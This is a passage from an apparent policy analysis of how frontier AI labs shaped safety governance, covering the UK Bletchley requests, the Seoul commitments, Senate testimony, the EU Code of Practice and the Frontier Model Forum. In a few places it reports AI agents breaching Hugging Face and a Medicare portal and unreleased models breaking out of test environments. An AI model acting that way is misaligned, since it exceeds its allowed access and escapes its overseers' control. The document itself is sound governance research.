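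OpenAI (2023) gave a much more specific answer than the question required. It restated its superalignment plan, including the four-year deadline and the pledge of 20% of its compute. It also described a new Preparedness team, which would track risks from misuse, including cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons, and models that copy themselves. By October 2023, OpenAI had therefore made the 20% pledge in a written reply to a government, as well as in a recruiting announcement on its website.

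Meta makes a useful comparison, because outside reviewers gave it the lowest score of the six companies overall but good marks on research.

### The Cambridge-led review

Within days of the replies, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared each company's policy with the government's 42 practices. Fifteen researchers in AI safety, governance, forecasting and related fields took part, and at least two people checked every score. A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for possibly meeting it and 0 for not meeting it, so the maximum was 84.

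| Company | Score | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Data controls: it seems to have read the question as being about users' data, not training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: it was still preparing its policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: it had not yet published its policy |
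| Amazon | 58% | Reporting: it did not mention model cards or commit to third-party audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights, and monitoring of misuse |

The percentages look more exact than they are. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is about one point out of 84, and a single reviewer could create it by changing a "maybe" to a "yes". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but that isn't quite what they measured, because a company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would have scored 50% without clearly meeting any.

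Every practice counted equally, so an area was worth more points if the government had divided it into more practices. Security was worth 16 points and research 8. Capability scaling was worth 14, and only Anthropic had a published policy on it. Anthropic led Google DeepMind and Microsoft by about 6 points, so having published first could explain its entire lead. Meta's low score was also partly due to its habit of releasing model weights for anyone to download. The government had written its section on misuse for companies that keep their models on their own servers, and acknowledged that many of the methods in it were unavailable to companies that release their weights.

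No company met the practices of letting outsiders examine its training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency, so labs had evidently not dictated the whole list. Every company met "Conduct research to advance AI safety". OpenAI met it with a deadline and a stated share of its compute, and Meta met it too, despite scoring far below OpenAI on the other items. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded the item too vaguely and should tighten it. They were right by the logic of costly signals, because officials can't learn anything about a company from an item that every company can meet.

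The review also turned the government paper's list of options into a standard. The government had said it wasn't recommending any particular combination, but the reviewers called the list "best practice" that companies "should be following" and worked out which companies were falling behind. Civil society groups can do this with any official list, even a voluntary one, which is a large part of why the exact wording matters.

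### What the nine areas left out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, thought the government had asked decent questions and missed the important ones. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares listed five steps he considered more urgent than collecting policies:

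1. Set limits on computing power, and more generally on capabilities.
2. Centralise and monitor AI chips.
3. Stop developing better chips.
4. Set up independent assessments of the risk each lab poses.
5. Have a plan for what to do when a lab reports that it can't safely continue.

Most governments would have rejected the second and third outright, but the fourth is harder to dismiss. Soares wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each lab's work was, so that the public didn't "have to just take their word for it". The government had suggested outside testing of individual models and independent audits of scaling policies, but neither would produce an estimate of the total risk a company was imposing on everyone else. A government would need that estimate to decide whether the company should carry on.

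The fifth point has also held up. The government advised companies to prepare to pause if their safeguards weren't ready, but its advice didn't cover the case where one lab stops and several competitors are a few months behind. Anthropic cited this problem in 2026 when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

Soares also objected to the wording of the research area. The phrase "identify and address" emerging risks suggests a lab that watches its models, notices bad behavior and fixes it before moving on. He thought it quite likely that the current approach to building AI would never be safe at superhuman levels. He preferred "prioritizing technical AI alignment research" because such research might show that an entire line of development should end. His point is fair even for readers who don't share his pessimism, because the government's wording covered problems with a lab's models but not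 with its business.

His colleague Matthew Gray, who read the replies more closely, found little to judge unless a company disputed the question or gave an obviously foolish answer. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and Gray couldn't say whether the difference mattered. MIRI ranked the companies in much the same order as the Cambridge-led group, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Meta last. The reviewers had only asked whether companies were doing what the government suggested. Soares would have given all of them an F because he was asking whether that was enough.

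### What Bletchley agreed

Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's formal text. China took part, and a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the roundtables. Civil society groups complained that the industry had set the agenda. Ministers told Parliament that the declaration put a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, but the declaration didn't adopt the 42 practices.

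The roundtable notes were blunter than the declaration. Participants in Donelan's session agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and could not replace government standards and regulation, and that companies needed better ones within months, not years. In another session, Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, and the other participants called for "a list of open research questions" and said scientists should design the tests AI companies use to prove their products safe. Governments, in other words, wanted their own research agenda. The summit commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science, which gave them at least a survey of the field not written by a lab.

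The companies' main concession was agreeing to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models, and those attending said they would work with the new AI Safety Institute on tests before release. OpenAI could later point to the British and American institutes' evaluations of its o1 models in 2024.

But the promise was voluntary. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The company may have had a good reason, but the Prime Minister had to answer questions about it in the Commons, and no law allowed the government to demand access.

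### Seoul: from a menu to a promise

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, did more than any other text to spread safety frameworks. The companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France.

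At Seoul, companies promised in substance what Britain had suggested six months earlier in the first area of its 2023 menu. They would specify thresholds, commit to safeguards at each one and prepare to pause. They also repeated most of the July 2023 commitments, including one to prioritize research on society-wide risks, which was no more specific than before. The Seoul commitments left out audits of training data, which Britain had added to the list but no company had let outsiders carry out.

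The leading labs had little to lose by signing the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind (2024) published its suggestions for the summit the day before it opened, calling for "a common, global approach" to frontier safety. The next day, OpenAI welcomed the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". OpenAI did already have a safety policy, as did Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Theirs were the only three available when METR, an organisation that tests AI models and had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, first compared them in August 2024. The summit turned these companies' existing documents into an international norm, which the other thirteen signatories had to work to meet.

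The signatories included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea, a much wider group than the seven firms that had answered Donelan. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, did not sign.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. These were 60% of the signatories, ten months after the deadline. IBM, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories not on the list.

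Publishing a framework is also easier than publishing one with the promised contents. METR checked each of the twelve for particular elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 of 12 |

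Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had published a policy with thresholds and with conditions for stopping both release and development. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All the signatories had agreed to do roughly this.

Still, the Seoul summit should count as a partial success. The number of companies with a framework quadrupled in about sixteen months, without a law requiring one. The commitment had a deadline, and unlike with OpenAI's 20% pledge, anyone could check whether a company had met it. But the requirements for what a framework had to contain were weak, and the companies fell short there.

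### Paris and New Delhi

Labs prepared for the Paris summit of February 2025 as though it would review their safety work. The week before, Google DeepMind released an updated Frontier Safety Framework. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted its new material on models that might deceive people. Three days later, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report on its promises at Bletchley and Seoul.

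The report shows how a company can account for its promises when it chooses what to report. It covers system cards, outside testers and security at length, but it doesn't mention the superalignment team, the four-year goal or the 20% of compute, which were the most concrete things OpenAI had told Britain about its research sixteen months earlier. The closest heading is "Societal Risk and Impacts Research and Public Benefit Initiatives", under which OpenAI listed a clean-energy hackathon and a product feature, a telephone number for reaching ChatGPT. Some of the other items there, such as research on whether its models treat users fairly, do fit what Britain had asked for.

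OpenAI also restated its "medium" risk limit for released models and said a revised framework was coming. The April revision dropped the limit. According to METR, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the new version, though it had named that risk to the British government in 2023 and again before the Paris summit.

The summit examined none of this, because the French hosts had moved its focus to investment, access and the public interest. The final statement, which was supposed to take stock of the companies' policies, noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul but included no request for new ones from frontier developers. Roughly sixty countries signed it, including China and India. The United States refused, as did Britain, which had started the process by asking companies for their policies.

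At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States returned and endorsed the final declaration, as did China. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made new voluntary commitments there to share anonymized data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments are useful, especially for countries whose languages the labs have neglected, but they have almost nothing to do with thresholds or pauses. That same month, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which leaves five of the six companies that had matched the Seoul text most closely.

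## Testimony and consultation responses

Hearings and consultations leave a fuller record than summit texts, which governments draft mostly in private. Outsiders can rarely tell which company suggested which phrase in a summit text. At a hearing, a chief executive makes proposals in front of senators, who respond on the spot, and a company's written submission to a consultation is dated, so outsiders can often see whether a lab asked for something before an official did.

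### How each channel works

The chair of a US Senate committee decides whom to invite to a hearing, usually in consultation with the ranking member, who leads the other party's senators on the committee. In May 2023 Richard Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee's first hearing on AI oversight. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he said that he and Josh Hawley, the ranking member, had agreed to hold more hearings, and that some industry leaders had already committed to come.

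Witnesses normally file a written statement at least a day in advance, with their full argument and recommendations and often links to research. At the hearing, they give a shorter version aloud before taking questions. Some also meet senators outside the hearing, and Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for doing so "privately in helping to guide what we're going to do". When a senator and a witness agree in public, either may have got the idea from the other weeks earlier.

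Federal agencies work under stricter rules when they regulate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. An agency that only issues a request for information has no general duty to answer the replies or explain why it didn't follow them.

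Even when agencies must consider comments, commenters have limited power. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged roughly two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, so that the rule will survive in court.

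### Altman asks for licensing, May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at Blumenthal's hearing on 16 May 2023 with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits.

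| Altman's proposal | How senators responded |
|---|---|
| An agency that licenses models above a certain level of capability and can take the license away | Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch wanted an agency too. Mazie Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme that would cover so much. |
| Safety standards based on "dangerous capability evaluations", such as whether a model can copy itself and escape | Kennedy asked him to send the details. |
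| Audits by independent experts | Blumenthal had called for testing and independent access before Altman spoke. |
| A threshold that spares small developers, based on computing power or, better, on capabilities | Jon Ossoff pressed him to name the capabilities. He offered persuasion and help with creating new biological agents. |
| International standards, with the nuclear watchdog IAEA as a precedent | Welch thought America should set its own rules first. |

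The main lab document behind Altman's testimony was the system card OpenAI had published with GPT-4 two months earlier. Altman told the senators that the company had spent over six months on evaluations, outside red teaming and dangerous capability testing before release. His example of a model that copies itself came from this work, in which the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for that ability.

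Licensing seems to be the most likely example of an idea that moved from a lab to legislators. Graham said an agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its license, and he and Welch both compared AI systems to nuclear reactors. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent body.

But Altman was one of several possible sources. Marcus also wanted an agency, and asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for drugs. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before. The most that the hearing proves is that OpenAI gave an existing idea a prominent backer. Graham was already convinced. When IBM's Montgomery said she didn't think a new agency was needed, he told her he couldn't understand that view of what might be the most transformative technology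 ever. (She preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, though she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for something more specific.)

Several people at the hearing saw a danger in taking advice from the companies. Marcus said that Big Tech's preferred plan "boils down to trust us", and warned of regulatory capture through rules that keep out small competitors and achieve little else. Blumenthal said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

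Senator Kennedy asked a company what the rules should be and then who should enforce them. He asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy then asked whether other people would be qualified. The transcript runs the next lines together, but Altman seems to have offered to send recommendations.

### Amodei asks for testing, July 2023

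Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the same subcommittee ten weeks later, alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, did not ask for a new agency. He made three recommendations:

1. **Secure the supply chain**, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. Frontier developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
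2. **Require testing and auditing.** New models should have to pass safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, with national security risks as the top priority.
3. **Pay for better measurement.** The science of testing AI was in its infancy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should oversee the work.

In practice the second recommendation was close to licensing, since a model that failed would stay off the market. Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome".

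He based his case for acting early on how quickly AI systems were becoming more powerful. He estimated a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year. Lawmakers who followed his advice to plan two to three years ahead would have been writing rules for systems 32 to 8,000 times as powerful as those that existed at the time.

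Amodei linked to three outside documents, a company proposal to fund NIST, and five Anthropic research papers, including those on constitutional AI, red teaming and interpretability. Senators had no paper they could read to support his most alarming claim, which came from a six-month study Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology. The study found that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, though unreliably. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems two to three years away would fill in the rest. Amodei described this at what he called "a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings.

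Anthropic had an obvious reason not to publish instructions for a biological attack, but withholding them left the senators relying on the company's word for its most important claim. They had no way to check how it had got from "some steps" to "all". The warning has held up reasonably well. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. The company was again judging its own model, though this time its finding created extra work for it.

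According to *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, senators of both parties stressed the urgent need for legislation. Their priorities only partly matched Amodei's. He had asked them to concentrate on dangers two to three years away, but Senator Richard Blumenthal's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, starts with immediate threats to elections. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions safeguarding supply chains, which was Amodei's first recommendation. It also lists Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms and the offshoring of AI jobs, neither of which he had recommended they pursue. Big Tech's role must have been an uncomfortable subject for Amodei, since Google was one of Anthropic's investors.

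The government later took up parts of the testing proposal. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests, but so had Marcus, and the senators chose a different department from the one Amodei suggested.

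### Altman returns, May 2025

Altman's second appearance, before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, is probably the most important lab testimony since then, because it shows how far a company's position can move once a proposal might harm its interests. Fortune (2025) reported that the hearing was about beating China, that the senators were largely friendly, and that Altman warned them against badly designed rules that would hold back American AI.

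Altman now wanted a single light-touch federal framework and more infrastructure for AI. When the chair, Ted Cruz, asked about a system in which the government approves models in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". OpenAI had taken the same position in the policy submission it sent the White House two months earlier.

Sam Altman's defenders can point out that he had never proposed licensing every AI system. He told Senator Hirono in 2023 that the scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. But he also told Senator Kennedy that there should be specific tests "a model has to pass before it can be deployed into the world", which is hard to distinguish from approval in advance. OpenAI gave up nothing by calling for a license in 2023, because Congress was not close to creating one. The theory of cheap talk implies that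 senators should have given the offer little weight until they had a bill for him to support.

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed the patchwork of rules Altman had complained about. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

In 2026 the labs resumed asking for rules, but legislators were harder to persuade. PBS News reported in September that the industry's warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). OpenAI remained the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026), which suggests that labs could still choose which legislative effort to encourage. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the company's stock market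 listing (Stan, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, 2026). Amodei's November essay on pacing AI had a chilly reception outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

Legislators also got information on subjects the labs had not chosen. After OpenAI's systems breached the AI startup Hugging Face, senators from both parties sent the company separate demands for information, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators with the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists no lab executive among the speakers. In Australia, a Senate inquiry asked Altman and Amodei to appear after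 an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal, according to *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026).

With an invitation of that kind, legislators start with an incident that the company has to explain, whereas Altman came in 2023 with a proposal and the senators reacted to it. The difference matters because the two labs appeared to be using their warnings to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

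### What the labs asked of the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments, including submissions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in March, and published the plan on 23 July. The consultation was a request for information, so officials didn't have to say whose advice they had taken, and readers can find out only by comparing the submissions with the plan.

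On the testing of models, the three companies wanted noticeably different things:

| Request | Who made it | The July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a federal body that tests frontier models with their developers | Anthropic wanted to preserve the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI wanted to remake it as a single point of contact for industry. | **Adopted.** The renamed institute, CAISI, leads the tests. |
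| Concentrate on national security risks | Anthropic and Google | **Adopted.** The plan covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. |
| Test foreign models as well as American ones | Anthropic | **Adopted.** Agencies are to assess adversaries' systems for security flaws and foreign influence. |
| Give the government expert staff and secure facilities for testing | Anthropic | **Partly adopted.** The plan calls for recruiting researchers and investing in testbeds. |
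| Shield companies that cooperate with federal testers from state laws on frontier models | OpenAI | **Not adopted** |
| Persuade other countries to accept tests by a developer's home government | Google | **Not adopted** |

Anthropic did best on this count, but it had asked for things that many others wanted. In October 2024, more than sixty companies, universities and nonprofits had urged Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, before the plan came out, so the government had already decided to keep a testing body. National security agencies also had little need for a lab to warn them about biological weapons.

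OpenAI's and Google's requests are more revealing, because each was unusual enough to trace and would have benefited the company directly. OpenAI asked for federal law to preempt, or displace, state law in return for voluntary testing. The White House didn't offer that bargain. It put pressure on states by telling agencies to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding AI funding, but it also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

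None of the adopted items required a developer to do anything. The plan described evaluating models "in partnership with" their developers, and a company could decline. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that legislation should make models pass tests before release, but Anthropic's 2025 submission concentrated on the government's ability to test. The March submissions alone gave little indication that any leading lab had once wanted compulsory tests. Anthropic welcomed the plan in July and said it still wanted mandatory transparency about safety testing.

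### The House of Lords takes evidence

British parliamentary committees publish calls for evidence, to which anyone may reply, and invite selected people to answer questions in person. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did both for its inquiry into large language models in 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta submitted written evidence.

The best-known passage in OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords committee was about copyright and had little to do with safety. OpenAI said it would be impossible to train leading AI models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. The committee was not persuaded. In its February 2024 report, it criticized firms for using such work without permission and told the government it had to act.

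The committee also resisted the industry's view of risk. It thought that fears of human extinction were exaggerated, and that the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety. It wanted more attention to immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and to the benefits of the technology. Three months earlier, the government had held a summit at Bletchley that focused on the risks frontier labs emphasized most.

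The peers heard growing concern about regulatory capture during their inquiry. Without assuming bad faith, they warned that officials who lack technical knowledge could come to depend on a small pool of industry experts and end up sharing the industry's assumptions. They recommended better training for officials, outside critics to challenge policy as it developed, measures of how new rules affect competition, and public consultation on proposed technical standards. They also wanted the government to handle conflicts of interest more carefully when appointing people from the private sector to powerful posts.

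Consulting on standards would help most with tracing influence, because outsiders could compare a draft with what each company had asked for. It would also give the companies another chance to comment, and they can afford more staff for this than most of their critics can.

### Who brings the evidence

The peers worried about dependence on industry's knowledge. A related fear is information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume or complexity of what they send it. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in American consultations. They collected 40 federal AI dockets from ten agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information, and kept only those that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

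The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were under two pages, mostly from individuals, along with duplicates and attachments, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations and checked the results against documents they had annotated by hand.

Businesses cited less than most other organizations. The ratios in the table control for comment length, and the last column applies them to the study's estimate of about four citations in a typical business comment.

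| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Compared with businesses, universities cited about eight times as many research articles, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that firms make informal arguments and leave the legal arguments to the associations that represent them. A lab that belongs to an association may therefore be responsible for some evidence that the study doesn't attribute to business.

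Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. But they overstate their results when they write in their discussion that industry cites significantly less of every type of evidence than every group except individuals. They found no significant difference between businesses and trade associations in how much they cite research articles, or between businesses and universities in how much they cite legal and government sources.

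The discussion is also misleading about self-citation, which is when commenters cite their own organization's work. It says that businesses do this most often, but 40.3% of the research universities cited was their own, against 15.6% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, they cited preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, more often than universities did. Preprints made up 75 of businesses' 117 self-citations (64.1%), against 38.5% for universities.

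Citing preprints may be less of a problem than it sounds. AI researchers of all kinds post them, and 43.5% of the preprints in the study later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Preprints made up 41.9% of all the research cited, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another after adjustment for length and organization.

Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. If any commenters are flooding agencies with their own material, they are a small number of organizations from several sectors. Officials could reasonably check how much of a long reference list is the commenter's own work.

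These results are weak evidence about frontier labs in particular. "Business" covers any company that commented on any of the 40 dockets, and a handful of labs could behave very differently without moving the average. The method may also miss the documents that matter most here. Safety frameworks and system cards are usually posted on company websites, and the study counts such company reports and blog posts as websites, not research. Its authorship data are less complete for websites than for research papers, so if a lab cited its own safety policy in every submission, the study might record few of those self-citations.

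Citations are also a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But a company can also persuade an agency with a three-page letter that has no footnotes, or in a meeting that is not recorded in the docket. Many of the 40 dockets have not produced a regulation, so there is often no final text to check for anyone's influence.

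## Codes, standards and bills that labs help to write

Drafting leaves better evidence of influence than most consultations do, because a code or bill goes through versions and anyone can see which clauses changed. In Brussels, labs commented on a code that independent experts wrote, and in 2026 one lab wrote a whole bill and gave it to US congressional offices.

### How the EU drafted its code

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the AI Act's Code of Practice on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including people from companies, universities and civil society. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text and ran four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

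None of the thirteen represented a lab, but some knew the labs well. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, had written *Frontier AI Regulation* with staff from two of the labs.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend working group meetings. Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs.

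Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave the largest technology companies privileged access. When the Commission set up the process, it said that model providers would meet the chairs separately because the code was mainly addressed to them, and that the AI Office would share minutes with the other participants.

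That is a good reason to ask providers whether a test is feasible or how long it takes, but a much weaker reason to consult them separately on how much risk the public should accept. They have no special knowledge of acceptable risk and a large financial interest in the answer. The same workshop could easily cover both kinds of question.

The duty to bring in outside evaluators is a useful provision to follow through the drafts, because labs had an obvious reason to resist it:

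- **November 2024:** The first draft called for independent experts to test models with systemic risk before release.
- **March 2025:** The third draft kept the duty but waived it for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider couldn't find a qualified assessor.
- **July 2025:** The final code has both exceptions. A provider using the second must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

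Industry had some basis for complaining that the duty went beyond the Act, since one of the Act's recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing", which seems to allow either. The chairs kept the duty anyway. The first exception could still remove much of it, because labs often release new versions of similar models, and the provider is the first to judge whether two models are similar.

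The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every provider of such a model would have to assess, but the third moved it to an optional list. Civil society groups attributed the change to industry influence. Another plausible explanation is that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. Under the four tests for borrowing, the evidence of lab influence here is suggestive at best.

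### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs also write guidance together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Five days before the launch, the founders had promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum to develop shared standards for frontier AI safety. The government's text therefore came first, but the companies presumably had some say in the promise, since they were about to announce such a body.

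The Forum published early advice on safety evaluations in 2024. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, including how to set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards. Its members have run most of these tests, so the reports contain practical knowledge that a government would struggle to get elsewhere. The reports also describe what members already do or could agree to do, and they are unlikely to include a practice that one large member strongly dislikes.

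Legislators can give such reports legal weight without citing them. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar clause about "widely-accepted" industry approaches. Neither text names the Forum, but its reports would be among the best evidence a company could offer that it had followed an industry consensus. The Forum can also revise its advice, and so change the practices these clauses refer to, without a vote by any legislature.

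### Standards bodies and a shared slowdown

Proposals made in 2026 would give arrangements like this a more official role. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. In September, OpenAI called for standards under American leadership.

An industry can fund its regulator without controlling it. American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. Control depends less on who pays than on who appoints the board, whether a public body can overrule it, and whether a company can leave when it dislikes a rule. American leadership doesn't have to mean industry control either. It could come from a government agency with its own scientists or from a few American companies whose practices other countries are expected to adopt.

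The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI proposal on governing frontier AI covered the preemption of state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess the models. Policymakers would have to build most of what the system needed to work. A state that accepted the proposal would give up its own law before knowing what would replace it.

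In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on the speed of AI development. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown within a few days of each other, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments. In one such case, 700 OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face.

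Under US antitrust law, competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk prosecution, and labs that agree to delay more powerful models could appear to be doing that. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption.

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout argued against such immunity that month in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). In her view, the companies' requests for antitrust immunity, a regulator of their own and preemption are all meant to free them from ordinary law. Companies can share safety information without permission to collude, she wrote, and immunity would let the largest ones form a cartel with great political power. She would rather strengthen lawsuits, whistleblower laws and enforcement by state attorneys general. Investors avoid products that carry heavy liability, she argued, so the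 threat of lawsuits can stop a dangerous product before anyone builds it. Spreading enforcement across many states would also keep a company from escaping it by capturing one federal agency.

Her argument works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. A lab that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so the threat of damages creates less pressure than the size of the harm would justify. Still, the labs would need immunity mainly if Congress did nothing, in which case they would be choosing the speed limit themselves. If Congress passed a limit that bound every developer, they would be obeying a law and wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves.

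### The FRONTIER Act

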